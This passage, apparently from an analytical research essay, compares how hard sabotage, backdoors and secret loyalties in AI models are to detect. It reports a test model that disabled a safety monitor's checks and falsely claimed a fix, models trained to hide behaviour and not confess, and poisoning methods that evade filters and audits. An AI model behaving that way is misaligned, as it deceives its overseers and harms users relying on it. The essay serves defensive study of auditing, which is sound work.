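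Direct evidence supports the third step. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained three models to damage the company's own work. The models' scores on capability benchmarks, including the science test GPQA, did not differ significantly from those of harmless versions.

A tester looking for sabotage also knows roughly what to measure. Confirming a one-point drop in score can take about 3,900 test items. By contrast, if a backdoor's trigger appears in one request in a million, a tester would need about 3 million random requests for a 95% chance of including it at least once, and would then have to recognise the bad answer.

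Broad damage also takes more poisoned data than a backdoor does. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a training set of 100 trillion tokens and a filter that removes 99.9% of poisoned text. About 287,000 poisoned tokens have to survive the filter to plant a backdoor, so the attacker must supply 287 million, or 0.00029% of the training set. If general damage required poisoning even 1% of the data, a trillion poisoned tokens would have to survive, and the attacker would have to supply 1,000 trillion, ten times the size of the whole set. The comparison applies mainly to outsiders who poison pre-training data.

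### How well can auditors find a backdoor?

In the best-known experiment, from 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained "sleeper agents", models that behaved normally until a trigger appeared and then misbehaved, for example by putting vulnerabilities into code. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. Adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour, could teach a model to hide it.

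Later research was more encouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that simple probes of such models' internal activity could detect when they were about to misbehave. When given one misbehaving case and one normal case, a probe gave the misbehaving case a higher suspicion score more than 99% of the time. Some probes worked without knowledge of the trigger. They could raise an alarm when someone used it, but they wouldn't reveal beforehand what it was.

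Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research towards a scanner that looks for the trigger itself. The scanner samples text from a suspect model, because the model may have memorised its poisoned training examples. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to give a fixed response to a trigger, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights.

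Sampling works less well when the trigger is a subject rather than a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested sampling on a model whose backdoor responded to users obsessed with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor.

An auditor without access to the weights has to rely on the model's answers. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) repeatedly fed six backdoored models their own output. This method found a trigger in 2.16% of rounds, compared with 0.83% when the tester repeated the same prompt, and neither method found a trigger in one of the models. Each round takes little compute, so a low rate may not matter much, but finding nothing after many rounds still doesn't show that a model has no backdoor.

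Backdoors have reached released models. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train R1. The text gave users a way around the model's safeguards. It is unclear how thoroughly DeepSeek had looked for such tampering, so the case doesn't show how often backdoors reach released models.

### How well can auditors find a secret loyalty?

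In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built models loyal to a particular politician, whom they don't name. When a user showed extreme views and acting on them would help this politician, the models encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants.

The researchers fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen 2.5, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, on about 60,000 artificial conversations. In some, the model showed the loyalty. In others, it refused because the user's views didn't meet the condition or because helping would have benefited a different politician. These refusals made the loyalty more precise. In new conversations that met the condition, the models showed the loyalty about 70% of the time. They showed it in at most 2.5% of conversations that didn't meet the condition and at most 1% of those about a different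 politician.

Lamerton and Roger then tested five ways of questioning the models. They asked about hidden loyalties directly, for example, or wrote the beginning of an answer and let the model finish it. For each method they collected 30 answers from each model, and they varied how much the auditor knew:

| What the auditor knew | Answers revealing the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
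| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| What activates this loyalty, but not whom it serves | 0% |
| Whom it serves, but not what activates it | 0–17%, depending on the model and method |

Each zero comes from only 30 answers, so a method's true success rate on one model could be nearly 10%. But every method scored zero on every model, which is good evidence that an auditor who doesn't know whom the loyalty serves will rarely find it with these methods. Petri, an automated tool that holds test conversations with a model, also failed to reliably tell the loyal models from the originals.

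*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that defenders have an advantage because a secret loyalty always serves someone in particular. In these experiments the advantage was small. Auditors could try many suspects, but they would need to test each suspect separately under each possible activating condition. Testing 100 suspects under 50 conditions, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 100,000 conversations.

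Like a drop in performance, a loyalty can be hard to recognise without a clean model for comparison, even for auditors who know everything about it. Petri brought out the loyalty in 40–50% of conversations with the three loyal models, but the smallest of the clean, original models also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations.

The models' loyalty didn't activate reliably in conversations unlike their training data, which may explain some of the failures. A more dependable loyalty might be easier to trigger, but a better-funded attacker could make a loyalty harder to find.

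### Is the training data a better place to look?

Lamerton and Roger had more success searching the training data. They mixed poisoned conversations with ordinary ones and had an AI model rate how concerning 100 random conversations were. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, seven conversations received the highest rating, and five of them were poisoned. At 6.25%, three of the five conversations with the highest rating were poisoned, and at 3.125%, one of the three was.

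A random sample of 100 at the highest dose should contain about 12 poisoned conversations, so this rating probably missed more than half of them. Lamerton and Roger argue that one suspicious conversation is enough to start an investigation. That is true as long as harmless conversations rarely get the highest rating, but at the lowest dose, two of the three conversations with that rating were harmless. The doses needed to plant a simple backdoor during pre-training are so low that a sample of 100 documents would almost certainly contain no poison.

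A saboteur's examples might be harder to find in the training data than a subverter's, which would reverse the usual comparison, though nobody seems to have tested this. Conversations that encourage political violence stand out, whereas lazy summaries and slightly wrong code resemble the ordinary bad data in any large collection.

A complicated loyalty may also leave more evidence than a simple backdoor. Lamerton and Roger trained both in the same way. The backdoor, which had a fixed trigger phrase, worked every time after 896 examples, while the loyalty took the full 60,000 or so. At about 1,000 examples, the backdoor also produced its hidden response to 21% of inputs without the trigger, so ordinary testing could easily expose it at that stage. By 16,000 examples, that rate had fallen to 1%.

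Attackers can also disguise poisoned data. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even when told exactly how the attack worked. In subliminal learning, a model passes on a trait through text unrelated to that trait. One model that preferred owls generated sequences of numbers, and another model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. This works only if both models are based on the same original model. An attacker might be able to pass on a bad habit in the same way, so disguised data could make sabotage harder to catch, as well as subversion.

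### Audits that do find hidden behaviour

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested an automated investigator on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The models had also learned not to confess. After questioning a model, the investigator made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

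With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of its runs. Its best tool, which had another AI model write many varied texts for the model under investigation to continue, raised this to 58%. But on the hardest group of models, the average success rate across all tools was only 22.2%. These models had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then had the stronger of two kinds of training against admitting it.

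The success rates are far higher than Lamerton and Roger's, partly because some behaviours, such as flattery, appeared in ordinary answers without any special condition. Every model also had a hidden behaviour, so the results don't show how often the investigator would wrongly flag a model without one.

Banerjee and Aarne think examining a model's internals can often detect backdoors that questioning misses. In *AuditBench*, tools for examining internals sometimes helped, but the best questioning tools did better. But most of the hidden behaviours weren't simple backdoors, so internal methods may still be better at finding those.

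Anthropic's audit of the three models trained to damage its work had the best result. Banerjee and Aarne would call these models subverted, although Anthropic calls them saboteurs. They deleted data, broke code or gave unhelpful answers, mostly in work for Anthropic. The audit also included two harmless models. Petri produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher had two hours to judge the results. He identified all five models correctly and put the chance that each of the three was a saboteur above 97%.

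The automated part of the audit flagged only one of the three models. The other two had average scores similar to the harmless models', although individual conversations contained obvious sabotage. In one test, a model asked to repair a safety monitor made the monitor's checks return empty results and reported that it had fixed the problem. The researcher found such cases by reading the conversations with the highest scores. Treutlein and colleagues emphasise that they hadn't trained the models to hide what they were doing, so the result is little evidence of how well the audit would catch a subtle attacker.

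### Small losses and noise

One objection to the claim is that a saboteur can keep the damage within the normal variation of test scores. A one-point fall on a 500-item benchmark would usually be within that variation.

But a developer can solve this problem by testing more, because broad damage slightly lowers the chance of success on every item and the evidence adds up. Even a million more tests won't reveal a backdoor if none of them contains the trigger. A saboteur who wants to stay hidden also has to do less damage, while a backdoor can cause great harm the one time the attacker uses it. Developers may therefore need much larger tests than they normally run to catch sabotage, but it is still easier to catch than subversion.

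### When sabotage is narrow

A saboteur who degrades a model's performance in only one subject has many of the advantages of a backdoor. General scores hardly change, and the tester has to guess which subject to check.

Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises a scheme that places loyalties on two scales. The first runs from a single trigger to conditions that the model judges for itself, and the second runs from one fixed action to whatever the model judges will help. The first scale would also suit sabotage. A model that is worse at everything has no condition that could conceal the sabotage. One that fails only at chemistry has a fairly broad condition, and one that fails only after a certain phrase has a very narrow one.

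NIST makes a similar distinction. It is optimistic about defending against attacks on a whole model, but calls poisoning aimed at a few chosen inputs "notoriously challenging to defend against". It also describes attacks on a whole subgroup of inputs, which need only a little poisoned data relative to the subgroup's size, and cites a proof that defences against them have basic limits. Another attack makes a classifier worse at chosen categories by manipulating the random numbers used in training, so the data would contain no bad examples.

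Sabotage is still easier to catch in one way, because people who need the damaged skill run into the failure in their normal work and can complain, whereas a backdoor's victims may never see anything wrong. If few people need the skill, few will complain, but the sabotage also does less harm. A backdoor's harm isn't limited in this way, because the attacker can choose where the trigger appears. Banerjee points out that a spy who had already broken into a company's code could insert the trigger there.

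This is the most serious objection to the original wording. The claim should be only that broad sabotage is easier to notice than subversion, because narrow sabotage may be almost as hard to find as a backdoor.

### Innocent explanations

After accidents like Anthropic's in 2025 and 2026, a developer who sees a drop in performance will reasonably suspect a bug first. A saboteur could exploit this by making the damage look like a common mistake.

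Like a low score, a suspicious answer to an unusual phrase can have an innocent cause, though it seems more incriminating. Microsoft notes that benign failures can produce behaviour that looks like a backdoor. Banerjee gives the example of xAI's Grok 4, which had apparently learned from posts on X full of Pliny's tricks for getting around safeguards. Including Pliny's name in a prompt was enough to remove Grok's safeguards, although there is no evidence that he intended this.

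Detection methods for subversion can also mistake ordinary differences for attacks. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) looks for backdoors in the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. In one test, the method flagged two of six clean models because they had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. Adjusting the detection score for the size of the weight changes removed both false alarms.

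A developer can often respond to a drop in capability without knowing its cause. If a new version is worse, the developer can go back to the old one and investigate later. This works for both accidents and attacks, but an attacker who still has access can damage the next version as well.

### When a few months are enough

A saboteur may not need to stay hidden for long. If rivals are only months apart, as Wildeford and Delaney think the United States and China are, a few months' delay could be the whole purpose of an attack.

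Suppose a company trains a model for three months and finds that it performs poorly. It spends a month tracing the fault to poisoned data and another three months training a replacement. The company has detected the sabotage but still lost four months. If it had found the fault after two weeks of training, it would have lost those two weeks and the time spent searching. These figures are invented, and there seem to be no published measurements of how much delay real sabotage of an AI model would cause.

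Subversion can also do its damage before anyone finds it, and it may have much longer to do so. Sabotage is therefore still easier to catch, but this is a poor guide to which threat is worse, because sabotage can succeed even if the victim always notices it eventually.

### Noticing, confirming, attributing and repairing

"Detection" can mean several things. A developer first notices that something may be wrong, then confirms that the change is real, traces it to a cause or a person, and repairs the model. The table compares how hard each stage is likely to be. The ratings are judgements because the experiments behind them used different models and attacks.

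| Stage | Broad sabotage | Narrow sabotage | Backdoor | Secret loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Fairly easy if the loss is large | Hard unless a test covers the skill or its users complain | Hard without the trigger | Very hard without knowing whom it serves |
| Confirming | Fairly easy with a clean reference model and enough items | Fairly easy once the developer knows the skill | Easy once someone finds the trigger | Hard, because it requires comparisons with other possible beneficiaries and a clean model |
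| Attributing | Hard, because accidents look the same | Hard, though the choice of skill may suggest a motive | Somewhat easier, because investigators can search the data for the trigger | Hard, though the beneficiary is an obvious suspect |
| Repairing | Easy with a clean earlier version, otherwise expensive | Similar, though retraining on one skill may be enough | Possible in small models, but other triggers may remain | Little evidence |

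Sabotage is clearly easier to catch than subversion only in the first two stages. Subversion may even be easier to attribute, because investigators can search for a trigger and ask who benefits from the loyalty. Neither clue identifies the attacker with certainty. For example, a rival could plant a loyalty to a politician in order to discredit him.

Some methods can remove a backdoor without knowledge of the trigger, but careless removal can degrade the model's capabilities, as sabotage does. *BackFlush* (2026) tested two versions of such a method on models that responded to their triggers 95–99% of the time. One version reduced the response rate to below 1% and left the models with a perplexity of about 6. The other reduced it to 1–4% but left the models with a much worse perplexity of 10–14.

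Banerjee and Aarne consider political bias easy to detect but hard to remove, because it may come from many examples scattered among trillions of tokens. Post-training can suppress the obvious signs and leave subtler ones. Broad sabotage through poisoned pre-training data could be just as hard to undo if no clean version exists.

Repair may also have to go beyond the model. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding model that secretly plants vulnerabilities for nine months before its developer finds out. By then, companies can't tell which of their code is safe and have to rewrite years of it. A sabotaged coding model would also leave bad code behind, but its mistakes wouldn't all be there for one attacker to exploit.
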